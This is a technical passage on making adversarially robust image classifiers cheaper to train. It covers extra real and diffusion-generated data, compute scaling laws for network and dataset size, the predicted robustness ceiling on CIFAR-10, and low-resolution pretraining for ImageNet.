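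The 7-to-3 ratio applies to residual networks on small images, and using it for transformers on ImageNet would require separate evidence. Deep networks can also be slower than their FLOPs suggest, because a GPU must compute their layers one after another, so it is worth timing a few training steps before choosing. For a CIFAR-sized task, RobustResNet-A1 is a much better starting point than a WRN-70-16 because it is 1.6 points more robust with about 13% of the computation per image. That saving applies to every attack step in training and every prediction afterwards.

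## Adding training data, real and generated

Unlike enlarging the network, enlarging the training set doesn't increase the compute needed for each training step. Extra data can also improve robustness more than it can improve ordinary accuracy. An adversarially trained network can correctly classify nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of test images.

### Why robustness can need more examples

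Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a very simple problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$$

The two class means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with entries of typical size 1. The vector $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $c$ is a constant. The noise may grow with $d$ because more numbers make the classes easier to tell apart.

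The classifier estimates $\theta$ with a weight vector $w$, the average of $y_i x_i$ over its $n$ training examples. It labels a new example by the sign of $\sum_j w_j x_j$.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1. With a single training example, each entry of $w$ is off by about 5, while its true size is only 1. But these errors are unrelated to the noise in a new example, so they mostly cancel in the sum. For a new example of class +1, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The sum is almost never negative, so one training example is enough for over 99.9% clean accuracy.

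An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. Moving every $x_j$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $w_j$ lowers the sum by $\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, and the errors in $w$ make this quantity large. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the results are roughly as follows:

| Training examples | Average sum before the attack | Reduction from the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 0% |
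| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 30% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 7,800 | 99% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 6,500 | over 99.9% |

Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the error in each entry of $w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. When the errors dominate, the attack lowers the sum by about $0.8\,\epsilon\,d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. For this to stay below $d$, $n$ must be at least about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $c^2\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. (Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many are enough for radii up to 1/4. The example uses 1/2 to make the effect easier to see.)

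Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning method has a robust error of nearly 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, every entry of the best available guess at $\theta$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract that guess from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other, and the data seen so far then gives no way to distinguish the classes.

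For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and doubling the height and width of the images would double this number. It doesn't predict how many images a real network needs, because photographs aren't drawn from two Gaussian distributions. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the form of the data. In a second model, every value is 1 or −1, and rounding each input value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

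Robust classification can also need far more data than $\sqrt d$. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the label is an arbitrary function of $d-1$ random binary values, and one additional, tiny value reveals the label. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny value and is always right. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which takes a number of examples exponential in $d$.

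CIFAR-10 has a mild version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained, but a network built to be provably robust had only 9% certified accuracy, the share of images on which an attack provably cannot succeed. Ordinary networks can learn from faint patterns that robust networks cannot use.

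### Unlabelled images and pseudo-labels

Most of the extra examples don't need human labels, which helps because labelling images usually costs more than collecting them. In the Gaussian example, a classifier trained on one labelled example labels new ones almost perfectly, so the other fifteen could be unlabelled. Two groups independently proved this for the Gaussian model in 2019 and applied the idea to CIFAR-10: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

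Carmon and colleagues used a three-step procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. Theirs had 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels, and they stay fixed from then on.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets. Carmon and colleagues used TRADES, with half of every batch from each set.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Carmon and colleagues removed anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million candidates. They then trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 images with the highest-confidence predictions for each of the ten real classes, though many of those labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

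With these 500,000 images, a WRN-28-10 reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Robust overfitting also disappeared. On SVHN at 4/255, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the true labels gave 86.4%.

Uesato and colleagues measured the value of labels more directly. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels. Even when half of the pseudo-labels were wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

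Uesato and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts, much like the natural and boundary errors discussed earlier. The boundary part is much harder to reduce on new images, and a network can learn to keep its answer stable around an image even if the answer is wrong.

Whether the images suit the task matters much more. Uesato and colleagues also used 80 Million Tiny Images, but selected images by search keyword and by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. With 200,000 of these images, a 34-layer network had 53.4% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 49.0%, below the 52.6% of TRADES with no extra data. They blame the larger share of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues trained their filter to recognise unsuitable images, which may be why 500,000 helped them.

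But the filter doesn't have to be perfect. When Carmon and colleagues replaced half of their images with random ones from the web collection, the extra data still gave a noticeable gain, and when about 80% of the images were relevant, the result was close to that of the full set. They also found diminishing returns, with 100,000 images giving about half the gain of 500,000, though they caution that they hadn't tuned the training for each amount.

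### Generated images

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available because its owners withdrew it over offensive content. Most tasks never had a comparable collection. The alternative is synthetic data from a generative model trained on the original training set.

Generated images can improve robustness even when the generator is trained only on data available to the classifier. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) argue that the new images only need to be varied and different from the originals. They tested this with a crude generator that fitted one Gaussian distribution to each class's 5,000 images. Its samples are coloured blurs, but a million of them added 0.93 points of robust accuracy when they made up a fifth of each batch. When they made up more than half, robust accuracy fell below that of training on real images alone.

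Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which generated images should be enough for a network of unlimited size:

- The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is accurate on realistic images.
- The generator almost never produces an image that happens to be adversarial for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

The generator doesn't have to produce realistic images in the right proportions. Image quality still matters, because a real network has limited capacity and uses some of it on unrealistic images.

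Gowal and colleagues minimize a weighted average of two adversarial losses, with a weight of $\alpha$ on real images and $1-\alpha$ on generated ones. In practice, $\alpha$ is the share of real images in each batch. They generated 100 million images with DDPM, an early diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) had also added a million generated images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.

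*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same recipe but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues of earlier sections.) EDM has a better FID, 1.97 against DDPM's 3.17, although people can't see the difference between the two models' images. Their version of EDM also generates images of a requested class, so the images don't need pseudo-labels. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

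| Network | Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.3% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | None | – | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
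| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 5 million | 800 | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Training the smaller network on a million EDM images made it as robust as training it on 100 million DDPM images, and took a fifth of the epochs. The smaller network trained on EDM images also did better than the larger one trained on DDPM images, with a fraction of the computation per image.

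Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, however many they have generated. With a million generated images, 30% of each batch is real, so a 400-epoch run trains on each real image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. With more than a million, 20% of each batch is real. The longest WRN-70-16 run used each generated image fewer than two times on average, which leaves the network little opportunity to memorise them. Wang and colleagues report that EDM data eliminated robust overfitting.

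The best share of real images seems to fall as the generated images improve, from 80% with the blurs to 20% or 30% with EDM. A 30% share also worked best for provably robust networks in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023).

Longer training accounts for part of the gains from larger collections in the table. The WRN-70-16 gained 5.2 points between 1 million and 50 million EDM images, but it also trained for five times as many epochs. The WRN-28-10 did as well with 20 million images as with 50 million, given a longer run. Someone who can train for only a few hundred epochs probably doesn't need tens of millions of images.

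The augmentation and weight averaging used by Rebuffi and colleagues provide some of the benefit over plain training without a generator, reaching about 60.1%. A fair estimate of what a million DDPM images add to a WRN-70-16 is therefore about 4 points, not 7.

### Where extra data helps less

Generated data is limited by what the generator learned in training, as Wang and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet show. Without generated data, a WRN-28-10 had 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, which contains Tiny-ImageNet, raised it to 31.3%. Most of the larger gain probably comes from the extra real images used to train the second EDM, so this result is not evidence that a small dataset is enough.

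More data can also widen the performance gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered test data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) analyses this gap in a Gaussian problem like the one above. Against a weak attacker, the robust classifier's disadvantage first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks. Against a strong attacker, it keeps growing towards a finite limit. The gap grows because the ordinary classifier learns faster from the same data.

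This result shouldn't discourage anyone from collecting data. The theorem's strong attackers include those who can move a typical example of one class to the midpoint between the classes or beyond, and robust classification makes little sense against such attacks. On CIFAR-10, the extra data in the table raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 93.3%, considerably narrowing the gap to the best ordinary networks.

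Prach and Lampert studied provably robust networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which makes a proof of robustness easy to compute. With total training computation held fixed, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. Increasing only the computation helped much less.

The full training set gave about 62%. If the pattern continued, six more doublings, to 3.2 million images, would give 92%. But Prach and Lampert found that the gains from generated images eventually diminish if the network stays the same size, perhaps partly because those images are of lower quality. The best network of this kind that they cite has 78.1% certified accuracy with a million generated images, but its training setup was more carefully designed.

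They could train the network to fit nearly all 50,000 original images with certified robustness, so it wasn't too small for that data. Extra capacity therefore helps most when there is extra data to fit. Uesato and colleagues' results also suggest this. With 200,000 extra images, their 34-layer network underfitted, and a 106-layer one was 3 points more robust.

### What making and filtering images costs

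Extra data can add computation even when each training step takes the same amount as before. Carmon and colleagues used the same architecture throughout their experiment, so the number of images processed at each stage gives an estimate of this added computation. The table uses the earlier figures of 3 forward passes per image for ordinary training and 27 for ten-step TRADES.

| Stage | Forward passes (millions) |
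|---|---|
| Training the filter, 117,000 steps of 256 images | 90 |
| Scoring 65.8 million candidates | 66 |
| Training the network that assigns pseudo-labels, 200 epochs | 30 |
| Adversarial training, 39,000 steps of 256 images | 270 |

Preparing the data took about 70% as much computation as the adversarial training, which ran for 28 hours on four Titan Xp GPUs. The filter and the scoring account for most of the preparation computation, and someone who already has suitable images can skip both.

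Generating images can take more compute. EDM takes about 20 steps per image, and each step runs the diffusion network at least once, so 50 million images need at least a billion runs. The 2,000-epoch training run that used them needs about 2.7 billion forward passes of the classifier, assuming a ten-step attack. The two networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the compute for generation is clearly not negligible. With DDPM's original 1,000 steps per image, 100 million images would take 100 billion runs.

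Filtering multiplies the number of images that must be generated. To get their set of one million, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% for each class. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* instead uses a random sample of one million from the same five million, to avoid bias from the filtering classifier. Filtering can also bring in a large amount of outside data through the filter's own training. The filter used for the 78.1% result above was trained on 940 million images.

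For CIFAR-10, most of this work can be avoided by reusing the images that Wang and colleagues generated, as other groups have done. On a new dataset, the user has to train a generator before producing any images, so it makes sense to try augmentation with weight averaging first, then a million generated images, and only then a larger set.

### Selecting a smaller subset

Some recent methods are designed to give the same benefit with fewer images or fewer attacks. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) keeps the multi-step PGD attack but applies it only to selected training examples, chosen by their position relative to the decision boundary and by their gradients. An earlier method, Subset Adversarial Training, selects examples on which the network is uncertain. According to the 2025 paper, uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, especially early in training.

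The possible saving depends on the share of images attacked. With ten attack steps and the plain cross-entropy loss, training on an attacked image takes as much computation as 23 forward passes, compared with 3 for an unattacked one. Attacking half of the images saves at most 43% of the computation, and attacking 30% saves at most 61%, not counting the work of choosing them. Attacking a tenth of the images with ten steps takes as much computation as attacking all of them with one step, so a method that selects this few has to be judged against N-FGSM and similar methods.

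Selection can also reduce the number of generated images. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) generates new versions of only the examples that a network is slow to learn. It finds these examples by clustering the network's outputs early in training. Earlier methods typically generate 10 to 30 times as many images as the original dataset has, so making at most one new image per original would reduce the number generated at least tenfold.

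Those experiments used ordinary training, so the benefit may not carry over to adversarial training. Lee and Chung found that replacing easy images with hard ones made robust overfitting worse. New versions of the hard images might have the opposite effect, because a network can't reduce its loss on them by memorising the noise in a single copy. Two short adversarial training runs, one with the selected images and one without, would test this with little compute.

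## Dividing a fixed compute budget between network and data

A larger network needs more computation per training sample, so a fixed budget covers fewer samples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets of many sizes to find the best balance on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data.

### The training runs

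They trained eight Wide ResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on seven sets of generated images. Five sets came from EDM, the diffusion model from the previous section, run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps per image. The other two came from newer generators, PFGM++ and DG. The FID ranged from 35.5 for EDM with five steps to 1.65 for DG. They trained each network separately on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from four of the sets, and on 5, 10 and 30 million images from the other three. That makes 232 combinations, and they added one run with 300 million images.

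The networks saw almost every image only once, so a longer run meant more new data. All runs used a ten-step attack, the TRADES loss with a penalty weight of 5, label smoothing and weight averaging. The best learning rate fell as the dataset grew, from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million. Someone who enlarges the dataset without retuning the learning rate may therefore underestimate how much the extra data can help.

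### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues took a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to language models in 2022, in the study known as Chinchilla, and added the effect of image quality. With their fitted constants, the loss on the test set is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training samples. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. $L$ is the TRADES loss. A second fit converts it to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the CW loss, which is about $1.2575 - 0.7496L$.

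Worse images raise the floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less. For a network of 267 million parameters and 100 million samples, the formula predicts 70.5% robust accuracy with 20-step EDM images, 69.5% with 10-step images and 65.0% with 7-step images. Compared with 20 steps, using 10 therefore halves the work of generating the images and lowers the predicted accuracy by about one point, but using 7 lowers it by about 5.5 points.

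The formula also predicted the losses well for two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had kept out of the fit. It did poorly on the worst set, EDM with five steps, so they fitted a more complicated formula in which low-quality data stops helping sooner. The two formulas lead to similar choices when image quality is high.

### What one training sample costs

The total training compute $C$, in FLOPs, is close to

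$$C \approx 7822\,N D$$

This estimate matched the counted operations of all their runs to within 1%. The usual estimate for language models, $6ND$, is about 1,300 times smaller for the same $N$ and $D$.

A language model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass adds 4 more operations. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image. The three stages of a Wide ResNet work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, so they use each weight about 1,024, 256 or 64 times per image. Most of the weights are in the last stage, and the average is about 146 uses. Adversarial training multiplies the compute by nine, because each training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes instead of 3. The product is $6\times146\times9\approx7{,}900$, close to the measured constant. Most of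 the difference from language models therefore comes from reusing weights, and much less comes from the attack.

The constant applies only to this type of network, picture size and training loss. A forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, so for another recipe the constant is roughly 290 times the number of forward passes per step. It would be about 6,700 for ten attack steps with plain cross-entropy, and about 1,450 for a single step. (The FLOPs that Huang and colleagues list for Wide ResNets are half as high, evidently because they count a multiplication and an addition as one operation.)

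### The best split

For a fixed compute budget, the loss in this formula is lowest when the first two terms are nearly equal. Their exponents are also nearly equal, so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With good images, ten times the compute is best spent on a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many samples.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used a simpler method: they found the best run at each level of compute and fitted a trend to the network and dataset sizes of those runs. For PFGM++ images, the fitted trend multiplies parameters by 3.6 and samples by 2.7 for each tenfold increase in compute. For the worst EDM images, it multiplies parameters by 5.4 and samples by only 1.9, since extra data of that quality adds little.

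The previous record holder was the WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on EDM images. It had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million samples, so its training took about $7822\times(2.67\times10^8)\times10^8\approx2.1\times10^{20}$ operations. The same compute can train a network of 79 million parameters on about 340 million samples. The table compares these two networks and the largest one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. Its predictions use the published constants and an FID of 1.65.

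| Parameters (millions) | Samples (millions) | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss from network size | Loss from limited data | Predicted PGD accuracy | Measured AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 | 100 | $2.1\times10^{20}$ | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| 79 | 340 | $2.1\times10^{20}$ | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| 366 | 500 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | 0.059 | 0.075 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

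In the earlier record holder, limited data contributed far more to the loss than limited network size did. The smaller WRN-82-8 balances these two contributions. It is 0.9 points more robust and needs less than a third of the computation per prediction.

The better split probably explains only part of the 0.9 points. It accounts for only about 0.4 points under the formula, and the smaller network also had images from the two newer generators and several times as many different images. AutoAttack accuracy is usually about a point below PGD accuracy, so all three networks did roughly a point better than the formula predicts. This is probably because their training data included some real CIFAR-10 images, about one in eight for the two newer networks, while the formula describes training on generated images alone. Real images aren't essential at this scale, though, since another network reached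 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images and no real ones.

The formula leaves out the compute used to generate the images. The largest training run used 300 million different images, most of them more than once. Generating them took at least 5.8 billion forward passes through a diffusion network, compared with 13.5 billion through the classifier during training. For a new dataset with no generated images to download, the best split would shift towards a larger network or towards using each image several times.

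### Training a smaller network for longer

A network smaller than the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs about 2.2 times as many samples. Each sample takes half as much computation, so total training compute rises by only about 10%.

The smaller network may have to make many predictions before it saves as much compute as its extra training used. Each training sample takes 27 forward passes, so 10% more training is equivalent to 2.7 forward passes of the full-sized network per original sample. Each prediction with the smaller network saves half a pass, so it saves compute overall only after about 5.4 predictions per original training sample, or about 1.8 billion predictions if the full-sized network trained on 340 million samples. The smaller network also uses less memory and usually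 answers faster from the first prediction, which may be a better reason to choose it.

Shrinking the network further soon takes much more compute. By the same formula, a network a quarter of the optimal size needs about twice the training compute, and one smaller than about a twentieth can't reach the same loss with any amount of data. These estimates may be optimistic, because Bartoldson and colleagues excluded all runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images from the fit, after finding that small networks underfitted large datasets. However, including those runs changed the constants only slightly, and the WRN-82-8 did well in this range.

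### What more compute buys

The next table applies the formula to five budgets, with an FID of 1.65. The times are for a single processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Samples | Predicted PGD accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 7 million | 19 million | 60% | 3 hours |
| $10^{19}$ | 21 million | 61 million | 66% | 28 hours |
| $10^{20}$ | 65 million | 200 million | 70% | 12 days |
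| $10^{21}$ | 200 million | 640 million | 73% | 4 months |
| $10^{22}$ | 620 million | 2.1 billion | 76% | 3 years |

The sizes are only rough guides. The three fitting methods give different optima, but the loss changes little near the optimum. For example, at the budget of the earlier record, the rounded constants give an optimum of 93 million parameters, where the predicted loss is almost identical to that at 79 million.

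Each tenfold increase in compute closes about 24% of the remaining gap to the floor, so the gains shrink from 6 points to less than 3. For someone with a small budget, a few days of training on good generated images should give most of the robustness achieved so far on CIFAR-10.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give a much more pessimistic estimate, finding that AutoAttack accuracy grew as compute to the power of 0.01. They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The networks had four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, and the attacks had one to ten steps. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the length of training and whether the data included a million generated images. The estimate is based on the best accuracy in each of 19 intervals of compute.

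With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute. This prediction is very sensitive to rounding, since an exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 30,000 times. Electricity use and carbon emissions, by contrast, rose almost in proportion to compute.

The WRN-82-8 reached 71.6% with only about five times the compute of the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues. This is compatible with their curve because they never used more than a million generated images, so their data didn't grow with the network. The curve shows how accuracy changes when compute increases but the recipe stays the same and the data nearly the same. They found signs of this themselves, as accuracy increased faster with compute in the runs that used generated images. In those runs, network size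 also mattered more, and the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less.

Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached only 60.14%, partly because they couldn't reproduce an earlier result. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues had reported 63.58% for a WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own training code, followed the published settings and checked them against the released code, but reached 59.92%. They suspect the method is sensitive to small details of the setup. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain Bartoldson and colleagues got from a sevenfold increase in compute, so anyone starting from a published recipe should first reproduce a known result at a small scale, preferably with the original code.

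### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited parameters and data, only the floor remains in the formula. At an FID of 0, meaning that generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones by this measure, the floor is 0.48 and robust accuracy is about 90%. The best generator in the study has an FID of 1.65, which under this formula limits robust accuracy to about 84%, however much compute is used.

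Even with perfect images, accuracy approaches the ceiling extremely slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. Under their formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that substantial progress requires better training algorithms and architectures.

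The exact ceiling is much less certain than the slow growth. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 at an FID of 0, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. The simple trend has no floor, and for PFGM++ images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below the main formula's floor of 0.56. All three methods fit the training runs, so we can't tell from those runs which is right at much larger compute. $10^{30}$ operations is about 700 million times the compute of the largest run.

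### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

One possible reason for a ceiling is that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. A robust network responds to features that people also use, so an attack on it may change what people see in a 32 by 32 picture, even though a change of 8/255 per pixel is small. In one example, the attack makes a horse look like something else to people too.

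Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack made their best network misclassify. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked picture, with low or high confidence, and then the original. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked pictures too.

The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, around 25 percentage points less than for the originals. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right on the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network classified correctly. This gives an estimate of 90.46%, close to the 90% ceiling from the main formula.

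A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. The others were too unclear to recognise. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

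The study gives good evidence that invalid pictures exist, but it is too small to estimate their number precisely. The judges knew the dataset and the purpose of the test. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the human error comes from pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack. Because the attacks targeted the network, the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed for them. The match with the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence, since the other formula gives a ceiling of 87%.

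A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Invalid pictures, which an attack has changed so much that they no longer clearly fit their labels, may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, while the network still had to learn the label "horse". Removing such pictures might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

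### The current record

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that has held up is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16, the largest network in the table above. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. They used a standard architecture, a near-optimal split of compute between network and data, better images and about seven times the compute of the previous record.

In July 2026, Bunzel still named the MeanSparse version of this network as the most robust, based on its standard AutoAttack figure. In their list of downloadable models, Croce and colleagues use the lower figure from the adapted attack, which puts MeanSparse second and the WRN-82-8 third.

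MeanSparse suits a limited compute budget because it needs no further adversarial training. Before the activation functions of a trained network, it adds an operation that suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. The idea is that these variations contribute little to clean accuracy but an attacker can exploit them. However, suppressing them also removes gradient information that attacks such as PGD rely on. Its developers also applied it to a RaWRN-70-16, a modified Wide ResNet, and reported that robust accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08%. Croce and colleagues now list that version at 68.94%, about 2 points below the network without MeanSparse. There is therefore no good evidence that MeanSparse makes either network more robust.

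MixedNUTS improves clean accuracy after training by combining the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, without retraining either. Its CIFAR-10 entry has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the WRN-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues. Gaining about 2 points of clean accuracy for the loss of about 1 point of robust accuracy could be worthwhile where attacks are rare, but every prediction requires running both networks.

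The 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison at this radius all date from 2024 or earlier. Slow updates to the leaderboard may be part of the reason, so a newer result could exist elsewhere. Someone who needs a robust CIFAR-10 classifier can download either of Bartoldson and colleagues' two networks instead of training one. The WRN-82-8 is usually the better choice, since the WRN-94-16 needs about 4.6 times as much computation per prediction for 2.1 points more robust accuracy.

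## Adversarial training on ImageNet and web-scale data

The largest CIFAR-10 runs depend on generated images because there are too few real ones. For ImageNet, the web can supply over a billion more photographs, though with captions instead of labels. The most robust published ImageNet classifier was adversarially trained on such a collection.

Before that, the record rose mainly through longer training on ImageNet itself. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record 38.6% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. It adversarially trained a Swin-B, a kind of vision transformer, for only 10 epochs. Liu, Dong and colleagues then trained a Swin-B for 300 epochs, using about 20 times as much compute, and reached 56.2%. Their larger Swin-L reached 59.6%.

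### Small pictures first, then full-size ones

Wang and colleagues introduced AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The method does most of its training on small images with a weak attack. Small images reduce compute because a vision transformer's compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches per image. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image has 196 patches and a 112×112 image has 49.

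The default settings on ImageNet are:

1. Small-picture stage: 200 epochs on pictures 112 pixels wide, with a single attack step of 4/255.
2. Full-size stage: 20 epochs on pictures 224 pixels wide, with three attack steps of 4/255.

AdvXL's full-size stage is a form of fine-tuning, but it starts from a network that already has 39.3% robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier would start from about 0%, so AdvXL's results are not evidence that short fine-tuning can make one this robust.

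Wang and colleagues tested several ways to save compute in the first stage of training a ViT-B/16, a base-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The table shows the accuracy of each finished network, after a full-size stage that was the same for all of them.

| Pictures in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels wide | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
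| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points and cuts first-stage compute to a quarter. Showing the network only a quarter of the patches saves as much compute but lowers robust accuracy more, presumably because it removes whole parts of the image. Neither method changes the compute needed for the full-size stage, so total compute falls only to about 38%.

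The weak attack in the first stage seems to do no harm. Using three attack steps instead of one doubled that stage's compute, by Wang and colleagues' count, but left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%.

The full-size stage raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points, from 39.3% to 52.5%. Most of this gain came from the larger images, since the network reached 50.6% with a single attack step in that stage. The other two steps added 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0.

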